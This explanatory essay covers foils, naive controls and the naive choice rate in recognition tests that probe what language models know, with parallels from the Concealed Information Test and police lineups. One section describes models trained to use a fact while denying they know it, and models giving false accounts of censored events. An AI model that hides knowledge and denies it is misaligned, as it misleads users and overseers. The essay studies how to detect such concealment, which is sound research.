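# Foils and ignorant controls in recognition tests of language models

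## What a recognition test asks of a language model

A recognition test puts a true option among false ones, the foils, and records which option the respondent favours. Psychologists have used one such test, the Concealed Information Test, on people for decades. It checks whether a person responds more strongly, in body or behaviour, to the true detail of a crime than to foils. Researchers now run tests of the same form on language models, usually to learn whether a model has knowledge that it does not state. If the model favours the true option, they infer that it has that knowledge. The inference holds only if a model without the knowledge would have chosen differently, which is hard to find out.

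### Reading a preference

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for" it gives a high probability to "all" and a low one to "of". Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A question can serve as the preceding text too, and the probability of a whole answer *a* after a question *q* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

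P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

An answer's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which can exceed one, so a long answer tends to score lower than a short one whether or not it is true. Testers often correct for length. A tester can also measure the model's preference by lettering the options and comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D", or by showing one proposed answer at a time and taking the probability that the model continues with "True".

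Behind these outputs lie the activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for every token at every layer on the way from input to prediction. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from them. The linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in 2016, multiplies each number in a list of activations *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

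*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives a version that averages this score over all the tokens of a text. The weights are learned from labeled examples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on questions paired with right or wrong answers, then used it to score answers to new questions.

These readings can disagree. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. The product formula gave "BMW" a score of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 0.98 on the probability of "True". The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than any reading of the outputs did, with an average relative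 gap of 40%. But probes can also pick up information in the activations that plays no part in what the model does, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### Why not simply ask?

A tester can often find out what a model knows by asking it. But *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to use a fact while denying that they know it. One writes replies that fit a female user, yet denies knowing the user's gender. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in models they had not altered. The Chinese Qwen3 models often give false accounts of the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, but they occasionally give the right answer, which is good evidence that they know it.

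Without such slips, the tester can't distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that never had it, because both can give the same wrong output. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) therefore reads the activations at each option instead.

Recognition tests can also help when nobody suspects the model of hiding what it knows. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 9% of the questions, the right answer never appeared in the sample, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the list.

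### The congress in Vienna

In an invented example, a tester wants to know whether a model has read about the International Congress of Bell Founders, held in Vienna in 1911. The tester asks where the bell founders met that year and offers four options, Vienna and the small Lower Austrian towns of Melk, Retz and Zwettl. The tester asks twenty times, shuffling the options each time, and the model always picks Vienna. Random guessing would produce this result about once in a trillion sets of twenty.

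The tester then puts the same question to a model whose training text never mentioned the congress. It also picks Vienna twenty times out of twenty. Most people would pick Vienna too, even without having read about this congress, because international congresses tend to meet in large cities with hotels and railway stations. The twenty repetitions showed that the preference was stable, but not where it came from.

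A model can pick an option for any of four reasons, and the tester can't tell which from the choice alone. The tester hopes to detect stored knowledge, meaning that the model learned to associate this congress with Vienna from the proceedings or a newspaper report in its training text.

The model may also infer the answer from related knowledge. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris from hints scattered over many training documents, none of which gave the answer. More often, the model uses a simple rule of thumb. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" just because the name sounds Swedish. They examined 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had used to study how a model recalls facts. A rule of thumb probably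 produced the answer in 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact.

Whether an inferred answer counts as knowledge depends on the purpose of the test. It should not count if the tester wants to know whether a document was in the training data, but it probably should if the tester is worried that a model can supply a dangerous fact.

Then there is plain frequency. Saynova and colleagues mention the prompt "Adam Doe was born in", which can draw the answer "London" because that city so often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule to separate this effect from a specific link. For an opening *p* and a continuation *s*,

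P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side can be large because *s* is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because *s* goes with this opening in particular, which makes the ratio large. "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by" may score well only because it is a common phrase. By their measure, in the largest Llama and OPT models they examined, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an older criterion would have counted as memorised were consistent with simply being common.

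Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, kept the questions and right answers fixed and varied only the fame of the foils, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 67.3% when the foils were less famous than the right answer and 58.7% when they were more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 64.6% to 55.4%. Accuracy hardly changed in several smaller open models, and Gemma 2 9B did slightly better against very famous foils than against random ones, perhaps because a world-famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out. The paper's more dramatic figures, on how often a wrong choice is more popular than the right answer, need careful reading because this is true of every wrong choice when all the foils are more popular.

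A tester cannot tell how an ignorant model will choose by looking up "Vienna" in a table of word frequencies. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the favourite answers of 105 models in 96 categories. In only 14 categories was the favourite also the answer with the highest word frequency. Models share strong preferences that word counts do not predict, so they have to be measured.

The wording of the true option can also give it away. If the list read "Vienna, in the great hall of the Musikverein", "Melk", "Retz" and "Zwettl", the extra detail would single out the first option to a reader who knew nothing about bells. A less obvious example is *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a model has read a book by offering it a passage alongside three paraphrases that another model wrote, so the true option is also the only one in the author's own prose. Gekhman and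 colleagues' most striking cases, in which the right answer never came up in 1,000 samples, have a milder form of the same problem, because the right answer came from a database and every foil came from the model itself.

### What ignorance would choose

A naive respondent is a person, a model or a specially prompted model that cannot know the fact being tested, so its choices show how a respondent would answer without that knowledge. A question has *k* options, consisting of the true option *t* and the foils f₁ to fₖ₋₁. P₀ is the probability that a naive respondent favours a given option.

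- The chance rate is one divided by the number of options: c = 1/k.
- The naive choice rate is how often naive respondents favour the true option of this question: n = P₀(t).
- Foil equivalence is the condition that a naive respondent is as likely to favour any foil as the true option: P₀(t) = P₀(f₁) = … = P₀(fₖ₋₁).

Under foil equivalence, the *k* probabilities are equal and add up to one, so *n* = *c* and the tester may compare the model's score with chance. Without foil equivalence, *n* and *c* can be equal only by coincidence.

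The chance rate and the naive choice rate can differ widely, as in the Vienna question. Suppose that naive respondents pick Vienna 80% of the time, Melk 10%, and Retz and Zwettl 5% each. The naive choice rate is then 0.80, but the chance rate is still 0.25. A model that picks Vienna in 95% of trials is 70 points above the chance rate but only 15 points above the naive choice rate.

The naive choice rate depends on both the question and its options. If the tester replaced the three towns with Budapest, Prague and Berlin, the rate might drop close to 0.25, and choosing Vienna would then be some evidence of recognition.

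### The missing "without" case

Ideally the tester would have two copies of the same model, alike in everything except that only one had read about the congress. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a definition. The counterfactual memorisation of a training item *x* is the average performance on *x* of models trained with it, minus the average performance on *x* of models trained without it:

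mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model does on *x*. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly as M. They trained 400 small models on each of three collections of text, giving each model a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. A stock-market notice that existed in many near-identical copies scored 0.036, since models could predict it well enough without having seen that copy. A news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28.

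The definition also applies to recognition tests. Let M be 1 if the model favours the true option and 0 if it does not. The first term is then how often models exposed to the fact choose Vienna. The second is the naive choice rate, for respondents that were not exposed to the fact but resemble the tested model in every other way.

Nobody can afford to retrain a large model this way. To check their measure against the definition on 50 sequences, Tiwari and colleagues had to retrain a very small model 50 times. It is also hard to say what "without" means. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted from the training data the exact sequences that a model could complete, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them word for word. Near-duplicates and shorter overlapping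 fragments had survived the deletion, and some sequences were predictable. Stricter filtering reduced the figure to around 1%. A fact is harder to delete than a string of words, because it may appear in other documents. Even if the proceedings of the bell founders' congress are removed, a delegate's obituary or the history of a hotel may still mention Vienna.

So every control in a recognition test approximates the missing "without" case. Of the three usual controls, one changes the model, another changes the question, and the third changes the prompt.

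The tester can withhold information from the prompt, for example by showing the four towns without the question. If the model still chooses Vienna, it did not need the question about the congress. Tiwari and colleagues similarly replace the true opening with random others and check whether the continuation stays probable. On their 50 sequences, this measure correlated with counterfactual memorisation at 0.71, which is encouraging but far too low to treat the two measures as interchangeable.

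Another way is to change the question to one whose answer nobody could have learned, such as the site of a congress that never took place. Duarte and colleagues use books published after the model's training data ends. This keeps the model the same, but the tester must argue that an ignorant respondent would find the new question as tempting as the old one.

The tester can instead give the same question and prompt to a model that lacks the fact. This comes closest to the definition in form. But unless the two models are very similar, they may also differ in how strongly they associate congresses with capitals, and that association produces most of the naive choice rate in the Vienna question.

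## Controls with innocent participants in tests of people

Psychologists can recruit people who do not know the fact being tested. Someone who was elsewhere during a crime and has heard nothing about it cannot know its details, but may otherwise resemble the culprit. Innocent people have been the standard control in the Concealed Information Test, formerly called the Guilty Knowledge Test, since the psychologist David Lykken introduced it in 1959.

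Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and Kremnitzer (2002), in *Trial by Polygraph*, explain the test with an invented bank robbery. The thief took $1.2 million from the safe at two in the morning and fled in a stolen Honda. An examiner fits a suspect with sensors for sweating, breathing and heart rate, then reads out possible getaway cars: a Nissan, a Honda, a Toyota, a Ford, a Chrysler. The suspect usually says "no" to each. People respond more strongly to things that are significant to them, such as their own name, so the thief's skin should conduct electricity a little better after "Honda". A suspect who knows nothing about the car has no reason to respond more strongly to "Honda" than to the other four makes. The examiner then asks about the sum and the time. The sensors pick up recognition rather than lying, and the stronger response appears even when the suspect doesn't have to answer.

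*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) reviews Lykken's 1959 experiment, in which some participants committed one or two mock crimes and others committed none. Using only skin conductance, Lykken detected 88% of the guilty participants and misclassified none of the innocent ones. The 88% would mean little without the innocent group, since an examiner can detect every guilty person by accusing everybody.

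### Why innocent people seldom fail

Lykken ranked each person's responses to the options of a question. The true option earned 2 points if it drew the strongest response, 1 point if it drew the second strongest, and 0 otherwise. He classified a person as guilty if their total exceeded the number of questions.

Suppose that each question has *k* options and that foil equivalence holds for the strength of an innocent person's responses. Then for each question

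P(2 points) = 1/k, P(1 point) = 1/k, P(0 points) = 1 − 2/k

and the total exceeds the number of questions only if the person scores 2 more often than 0. If the responses to different questions are independent, an innocent person fails a test of six questions with five options each 7.7% of the time. With ten questions the figure is 4.4%, and a sixth option in each of the ten brings it down to 1.7%. It makes no difference how nervous the person is or how much they sweat, because the calculation uses only the order of the responses. This is why Ben-Shakhar can write that an innocent suspect's risk depends only on the numbers of questions and options, so long as no details have leaked.

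The argument also depends on foil equivalence and fails badly without it. Suppose the true options are more exciting than the foils for some unrelated reason, and an innocent person responds most strongly to them 40% of the time and second most strongly 20% of the time. Under the same rule, 41% of innocent people would be judged guilty in a test of six questions and 43% in a test of ten, and the error rate approaches 50% as the test gets longer. Adding questions to a model test will likewise protect against false conclusions only if the tester has accounted for any such difference between the foils and the true options.

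*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) cites a finding by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad that asking twelve different questions once each separated the guilty from the innocent much better than asking one question twelve times. The tester who asked about the bell founders' congress twenty times would likewise have done better to ask about twenty different facts from its proceedings.

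Laboratory results roughly match the calculation. Across the studies Elaad pooled, examiners wrongly attributed knowledge to 4.1% of innocent participants and missed 19.4% of guilty ones. Several experiments with nine or more questions produced no false positives.

When Ben-Shakhar wrote his review, researchers had published only two field studies of real investigations, both on Israeli police cases. The false positive rates were 2% and 5%, as low as in the laboratory, which suggests that the details had not leaked in those cases. But the examiners missed 42% of guilty suspects in one study and 20% in the other. They had asked each suspect only around two questions, straight after a different polygraph test that may have dulled the suspects' responses. Guilty suspects may also have failed to notice a detail or forgotten it. In tests of models, too, a preference for the true option, measured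 against controls, is probably much stronger evidence of knowledge than the lack of a preference is of ignorance.

### Trying the questions on people who know nothing

Foils should seem no different from the true option to people who know nothing about the crime, so an examiner can check the foils on such people. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, who refer to Lykken for the details, recommend two checks before any suspect takes the test. In one, the examiner asks such a person to guess the answers, which shows whether the true option is more plausible than the foils. In the other, the examiner reads the options aloud and records the person's bodily responses, which shows whether the true option provokes a stronger response, as it can even when nobody would guess it.

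An experiment with a trivia quiz shows that the two checks can disagree. In *Memory-Based Deception Detection* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2018), students could earn a bonus by answering ten questions correctly. The last two were so obscure that at most 6% of people in a pilot could answer either. The students worked at home, and many looked the answers up. All of them then took a Concealed Information Test based on reaction times, in which they had to deny recognising both the true answers and the foils. People take longer to deny recognising something familiar.

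The 142 students who had cheated on their own initiative took an average of 493 milliseconds to deny the obscure true answers and 472 to deny the foils. The 45 who had not looked up the answers took 483 and 481 milliseconds, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the easy questions, whose answers they knew, the same 45 took 478 milliseconds to deny the true answers and 461 to deny the foils, so the method did work on them.

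Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone to pick the right answers from lists of five. The 45 students who had not cheated picked the obscure right answers 39% of the time, nearly double the chance rate of 20%. Some may have half-remembered a name or found it more plausible than the others, but their reaction times showed no sign of whatever guided their guesses. A tester who reads a model's activations therefore needs to measure the naive choice rate from activations, not from the model's written answers.

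Forced-choice tests rely even more on ignorant people's guesses. The examiner asks someone who claims ignorance to pick one of two answers to each question. An honest person should be right about half the time, while a liar who avoids the true answers may be wrong suspiciously often. The danger to innocent people is reversed here, because it comes from foils that are too attractive.

Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024), in *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment*, simulated an inquiry into membership of a terrorist organisation by having students deny that they attended their own college. The researchers and six third-year students wrote 115 questions about details such as the college president's name and whether drivers need a windshield permit or a student card to enter. They then tried the questions on 20 people from outside the college and dropped the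 24 questions for which fewer than 30% or more than 70% of these outsiders chose the true answer.

The researchers then ran a pilot with insiders, a step they believe was new in constructing such tests. Twenty students at the college answered the remaining 91 questions, and the researchers dropped the 45 that fewer than 80% got right. That was almost half of the questions, even though people from the same college had written them expecting any student to know the answers. Without this pilot, an examiner would often have mistaken ordinary ignorance for honesty.

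The final test had 46 questions. The researchers counted anyone with 16 or fewer right answers as a liar, and caught 31% of the 277 students who took it. All the students were lying, so the study did not measure how many honest outsiders would fail. The researchers instead calculated that rate by assuming that outsiders have a 50% chance of choosing the true answer to each question, in which case just under 3% would score 16 or less. But if outsiders chose the true answer 40% of the time, which the 30–70% rule allows, nearly 30% would. The error is smaller if outsiders favour the true answer on some questions and avoid it on others, but the rule does not require such a balance. A model tester should run both pilots, one with models that lack the fact to measure the naive choice rate, and one with models that have it to check whether the test can detect knowledge.

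### Mock witnesses

The outsider pilot comes from research on police lineups. Ashkenazi and colleagues credit it to Doob and Kirshenbaum, who published an article on lineup bias in 1973. A lineup is a recognition test in which the suspect appears among several foils. If the witness said the robber had red hair, and only the suspect has red hair, anyone who has read the description can pick him out. To check for this, researchers give the description to mock witnesses, people who never saw the crime, and ask them to find the suspect.

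In *The Effects of Alcohol Intoxication on Accuracy and the Confidence–Accuracy Relationship*, for example, 37 mock witnesses received only the perpetrator's hair colour, eye colour, build, height and facial hair. If the lineup is fair, their choices should spread evenly over its members. Researchers often sum up the spread in a measure by Tredoux, the effective number of options. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of mock witnesses who choose each of the *k* members,

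E = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

E equals *k* when all the shares are equal, and 1 when everyone chooses the same option. In the Vienna question, naive respondents chose the four towns 80%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the time. The squares of these shares add up to 0.655, so E is about 1.5, meaning that for an ignorant respondent the four options were equivalent to about one and a half equally likely ones.

The six-person lineups in the alcohol study had effective sizes between 4.24 and 5.35. The *Eyewitness Lineup Identity (ELI) database* gives average effective sizes of 4.00, 5.27 and 6.62 for lineups of 6, 9 and 12 people, so six extra foils added fewer than three plausible members. These figures come from the choices people made in lineups without the culprit, after watching a video of the crime.

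E does not show which option naive respondents favor. If 80% of them chose Melk and 10% Vienna, E would still be 1.5, but picking Vienna would now be good evidence of knowledge. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* therefore also reports the share of mock witnesses who choose the suspect. This share is the naive choice rate, which should be one in six in a fair lineup of six.

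The police cannot tell from either number which foil to replace. The Dutch procedure, which *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* follows, is more direct. The researchers showed the suspect and possible foils to four mock witnesses, who pointed out anyone who stood out for any reason. The researchers then replaced or dropped several foils on this advice and held a second round. A model tester can do much the same by finding the options that naive models almost never choose and replacing them before the real test.

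### Fourteen wrong answers out of twenty

Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes a Dutch case in which the naive choice rate mattered a great deal. A 29-year-old man, whom Jelicic calls Randy, had stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he remembered nothing of it. Forensic scientists reconstructed the killing from blood spatter and wounds, and neither Randy nor his lawyer saw the result. The reconstruction provided 25 questions with two possible answers each. One asked whether the victim had one wound in the chest and two in the neck, or the other way round.

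Ten forensic psychologists picked the answer they found more plausible for each question. Their choices favored one answer too heavily on five questions, so those were not used. Randy answered the other 20 and got 14 wrong.

If an ignorant person has an even chance on each question, the probability of at least 14 wrong answers is

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.5²⁰, for i from 14 to 20, = 0.058

This result is suggestive, but it misses the usual 5% threshold. With fifteen wrong answers, the probability would have been 0.021. The calculation also assumes that ignorant people choose the foils 50% of the time. If the foils were slightly more plausible than the truth, so that ignorant people chose them 60% of the time, the probability of at least 14 wrong answers would be 0.25. A panel of ten could easily fail to reveal this bias, since a six-to-four vote is hard to tell from an even split. Randy's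 ignorance also differed somewhat from the panel's, because he knew his girlfriend, the flat and himself.

Jelicic concludes from the 0.058 that there was a less than 6% chance that the amnesia was genuine. That inference is wrong even if the 50% is right, because 0.058 is the probability of at least 14 wrong answers given genuine amnesia. Calculating the probability of genuine amnesia given the answers requires Bayes' rule and two more quantities: how often people who feign amnesia get at least 14 wrong, and the prior probability that the amnesia was genuine.

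Nobody knows either quantity for this case, but the 31% of liars whom Ashkenazi and colleagues caught can stand in for the former. If genuine and feigned amnesia were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it was genuine is

0.058 × 0.5 / (0.058 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.5) = 0.16

If the prior probability that the amnesia was genuine is 90%, the test result lowers it to 63%. If the prior is 10%, the result lowers it to 2%. If ignorant people picked the foils 60% of the time, a prior of 50% would fall only to 45%, and the test would have given the court almost no evidence. There was other evidence against Randy, including a very high score on a questionnaire for feigned symptoms, and the court did not believe him. Likewise, when a model's result would be rare among naive models, the tester should not report that rarity as the probability that the model is ignorant.

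### Innocent people who know the details

A perfect set of foils does not protect an innocent person who has read about the crime in a newspaper. Leakage can even happen during an experiment. An obscure question in the trivia quiz asked who wrote the memoir *Wishful Drinking*. Its author, Carrie Fisher, died halfway through the study, and some news reports mentioned the book. Geven and colleagues discarded the data of 44 students tested that week and wrote a new question.

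Psychologists call people who took no part in a crime but know its details informed innocents. *It's a match!?* (Geven, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Bradley and Rettinger in which one group acted out the murder and robbery of a medical mannequin. A second group waited in the laboratory and knew nothing about the crime. A third group took no part but learned the details, and they also responded more strongly to the true options.

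How closely informed innocents resemble the guilty depends on when they are tested. In two experiments that Ben-Shakhar reviews, examiners could not tell the two groups apart immediately after the mock crime. When the examiners waited, informed innocents responded less strongly than the guilty because they had forgotten more of the details. Because this difference depends on memory, the test would not distinguish the guilty from an innocent person who had followed the case closely.

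Bradley and Warfield proposed a remedy in 1984. The examiner asks, "Did you kill Mr X with a knife?" instead of asking whether Mr X died by a gun or a knife. An informed innocent can then truthfully say "no", while the culprit has to lie. When Bradley and colleagues compared the two kinds of question, asking about actions reduced false positives among informed innocents, but half of them still failed. Gamer later found no benefit. We would expect his result if the body responds to recognition, since an informed innocent recognises the knife however the examiner phrases the question. Rewording therefore gives innocent people little protection, and even the 50% error rate in Bradley's study would be unacceptable.

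In *Leakage of Relevant information in the GKT*, Ben-Shakhar, Gronau and Elaad added items that every participant knew but that were unrelated to the crime, and required participants to press a key in response to them. This somewhat reduced false positives among innocent participants who knew details of the crime.

It is better to prevent the leak, or to test before it happens. Ben-Shakhar and colleagues recount the case of Moshe Azaria, a man with a mild intellectual disability whom an Israeli court convicted of murdering a boy, largely on his own confession. Shortly after the confession, a polygraph examiner had asked him how the boy died. He responded more strongly to the false answer, "a rag stuffed into the victim's mouth", than to the true one, a rope around the neck. The court never heard of this result. Investigators then apparently fed him the details during a long day of questioning,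 after which the same test could no longer have supported his innocence.

Japan is the only country where police use the test widely, with about 100 examiners handling some 5,000 cases a year. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) describes the examiners' precautions. They urge investigators to request the test early, before details spread, and they check what the media have reported. They also show the suspect every option beforehand and ask whether any is familiar or feels different from the rest. If the suspect points out the true option, the examiners drop the question.

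This preview also helps the examiner find preferences that a pilot with other people could not reveal. Matsuda and colleagues give the example of a suspect who bought a watch a few days before being tested about stolen jewellery. The word "watch" might draw a strong response only from this suspect, so the examiner replaces it or discards the question. The examiner then reads out the four to six options three to five times, in different orders to even out any effect of position.

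When Japanese courts weigh a test result, they ask whether the defendant could have heard the detail in an interrogation or through rumour, had some private reason to respond to it, or guessed it. The same possibilities apply to a model that favours a true option. Even with sound foils, its preference can show that it has the fact but not which text the fact came from.

### When the foils are too close

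An examiner can also guard against leakage by asking about finer details. Newspapers may report that the robbers escaped by car, but not that the car was a Citroën. Japanese examiners therefore often ask about the make, though the culprit may not remember it.

Geven and colleagues tested this in 2019 with pairs of students who planned a mock robbery. Each student learned some details in general terms, such as "car", and others in specific terms, such as "Citroën". The reaction-time test then presented half of each kind at the level the student had learned and half at the other level. The researchers analysed data from 136 students. These students took about 14 milliseconds longer to respond to the true option than to the foils when the detail was general in both learning and test, and 21 milliseconds longer when it was specific in both. The effect disappeared when the levels did not match.

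Students who had learned only "car" did not respond to "Citroën". This is encouraging, because they stand in for innocent people who have read a vague report. But students who had learned "Citroën" did not respond to "car" either, although they knew that a Citroën is a car. Earlier work with skin conductance had found some carry-over from "apple" to "fruit", so the lack of carry-over here may be specific to fast reaction-time tests. The students had also memorized the plan, while an actual robber might remember much less about the make of the car. In a test of a language model, the question and options should likewise state the fact as specifically as the training text did.

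Specific options also tend to resemble each other more, which can weaken the response to the true option even when the culprit remembers everything, because that response depends partly on the option standing out. Geven and colleagues cite an experiment by Sauerland and others that used the test on eyewitnesses' memory for faces. The foils closely matched the culprit, and the stronger response to the culprit's face almost vanished, even though the witnesses were cooperating. Foils this close would protect innocent suspects very well, but the test would rarely detect a culprit.

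Foils can be equivalent to the true option without closely resembling it. Someone who knows nothing about a jewellery theft has little reason to pick a necklace over an earring, a watch, a brooch or a ring, while the thief can immediately tell which was stolen. Likewise, a model without the fact should be as likely to choose each foil as the true option, and a model that has the fact should easily reject the foils.

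## Choosing the foils

An examiner who lists five pieces of jewellery can judge fairly well whether one would stand out to a person. The same judgment is less reliable when the test is for a language model, which can respond to differences that people overlook, such as the number of tokens in a name. A tester therefore has to match the foils to the true option on more features than an examiner would. Each way of choosing foils matches some of these features but not others.

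### Seven ways to give Vienna away

The options below are all for the question of where the bell founders met in 1911. A model that was trained on no text about the congress could favour Vienna in every row.

| What differs | Options | Why Vienna stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer type | Vienna; Franz Joseph; bronze; the Danube | Only Vienna is a town. |
| Level of detail | Vienna; the abbey at Melk; the town hall in Retz; the brewery in Zwettl | Answers to such questions usually name a town, not a building. |
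| Frequency in text | Vienna; Melk; Retz; Zwettl | "Vienna" is by far the most common name. |
| Link with the subject | Vienna; Budapest; Berlin; Rome (the question mentions the Austrian hosts) | "Vienna" often appears near "Austrian". |
| Length | Vienna; Frankfurt an der Oder; Santiago de Compostela; Newcastle upon Tyne | The product of token probabilities tends to be lower for long names. |
| Style | Wien; Prague; Rome; Warsaw | Only "Wien" is in German, as if someone had copied it from the proceedings. |
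| Tokenisation | Vienna, Austria; Berlin; Prague; Rome | "Austria" is easy to predict after "Vienna", which raises the average score per token. |

When foils come from a database, some may accidentally be a different kind of thing from the right answer. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, built a test of facts from Wikidata, a public database that usually lists a country's head of government as a named person but sometimes as a job title, such as "president". They used GPT-4 to flag answers that stood out, then decided case by case. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, deliberately replaced every foil with an unrelated city name, which should make the right answer trivial to find. They sent the questions that models still got wrong to human reviewers.

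A foil at a different level of detail from the correct answer may also be true. If a question about someone's birthplace offers both "Vienna" and "Austria-Hungary", both can be right. Gekhman and colleagues left out birthplaces and headquarters for this reason, and asked only about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They also wanted answers that are hard to guess. A question about a spouse has billions of possible answers, while one about a capital city has only about 200.

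A subject's name can point to the answer. A model can guess the maker of the Apple Watch from the name alone, so Wiland and colleagues removed subjects whose names resembled the answer, using shared tokens and approximate string matching to find them. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the right answer, but their filter missed the question about the Volvo B58 bus because the database answer was "Volvo Buses" and the question contained only "Volvo". The name in the question may have helped their probe rank the Volvo answers first.

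Option length matters whether a tester reads a model's activations or its outputs. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) describes models that answer questions about images and tend to favour longer options. The researchers translated one model's activations into predictions at each layer. The early layers showed almost no preference for long wrong options over short right ones. A steady preference appeared at layer 14, well before layer 24, where the model typically settled on its answer. A probe on the middle layers could easily pick up this preference.

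Style is harder to separate from knowledge. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. In one question, about what a child under 14 may do independently, the right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one foil changes "minor" to "various". Only "minor" matches the wording of the Civil Code, so a reader who knows the code could pick the right option without seeing the question. Length was a weak cue in this exam, since always picking the longest option would score 27.8%, against a chance rate of 25%.

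The effect of tokenisation depends on how the tester scores the options. Suppose that a model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.02 after the question and "Vienna" 0.01. After "Vienna" it gives a comma 0.5, and after the comma it gives "Austria" 0.9. The two common scores for "Vienna, Austria" are then

product: 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.0045

geometric mean: (0.0045)^(1/3) = 0.165

"Vienna, Austria" scores less than a quarter as much as "Berlin" by the product of the token probabilities, but eight times as much by their geometric mean, which testers use to correct for length. Wiland and colleagues found that averaging over tokens usually gave worse results, probably for this reason. They recommend the plain product, though they add up logarithms, which gives the same ranking.

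The product can be low for a correct answer if its wording is rare. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it gave "U.S. of A." a lower one because hardly anyone writes it that way. The tester also has to check how each model splits the answers into tokens. One version of BERT, an early model from Google, keeps "Togo" whole and another splits it in two, while RoBERTa splits 88% of country names.

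### Foils that a person or a model writes

The usual method is to give a writer the question and the true option and ask for plausible alternatives. Exam writers have a rule of thumb for checking the result, which Song and Park report: each foil should attract at least about 5% of the people who take the exam, unless more than 90% of them answer correctly. Another check is whether the foils attract about equally many people. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) compares the entropy of students' wrong answers, a measure of how widely they spread, with the entropy of an even spread. Song and Park calculate something similar from a model's probabilities. If pᵢ is an option's share of the probability that the model does not give to its favourite, then

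H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂(k − 1)

H is 1 when the remaining options are equally attractive and 0 when one of them takes everything.

Neither check detects the most important fault in a recognition test, which is that respondents who don't know the answer favour the true option over the foils. In the Vienna question, naive respondents choose Melk 10% of the time and Retz and Zwettl 5% each, so every foil passes the 5% rule. The foils' shares of the wrong answers are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives an H of 0.95. Both checks therefore rate these foils as good, even though 80% of naive respondents pick Vienna. The checks compare the foils only with each other, but foil equivalence also requires comparing them with the true option.

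Models can write foils cheaply. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) suggests that even small models may do it well enough, because inventing a plausible wrong answer should be easier than knowing the right one, but does not test this. A more serious worry is that a model may recognise its own writing. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new foils for 113 exam questions and a second model confirm that they were wrong. When shown only the options, Sonnet picked the right one 38.1% of the time with the new foils and 27.4% with the original ones. The difference could be chance with so few questions, but a tester can easily avoid the risk by having a model from another family write the foils.

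Foils written by a model need not give away the answer. *SciCustom* (2026) generates questions from scientific texts. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw a simplified question and the options but not the text, it answered only 22% correctly. This is close to guessing, so the foils were at least as tempting as the correct answer to a reader without the source.

A plausible foil can also turn out to be an acceptable answer, so someone has to check each foil against the facts. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), which prompts models to reason their way to foils, notes that researchers still mostly grade such foils by comparing their wording with that of human-written foils, and that this cannot reliably distinguish a good foil from a second right answer.

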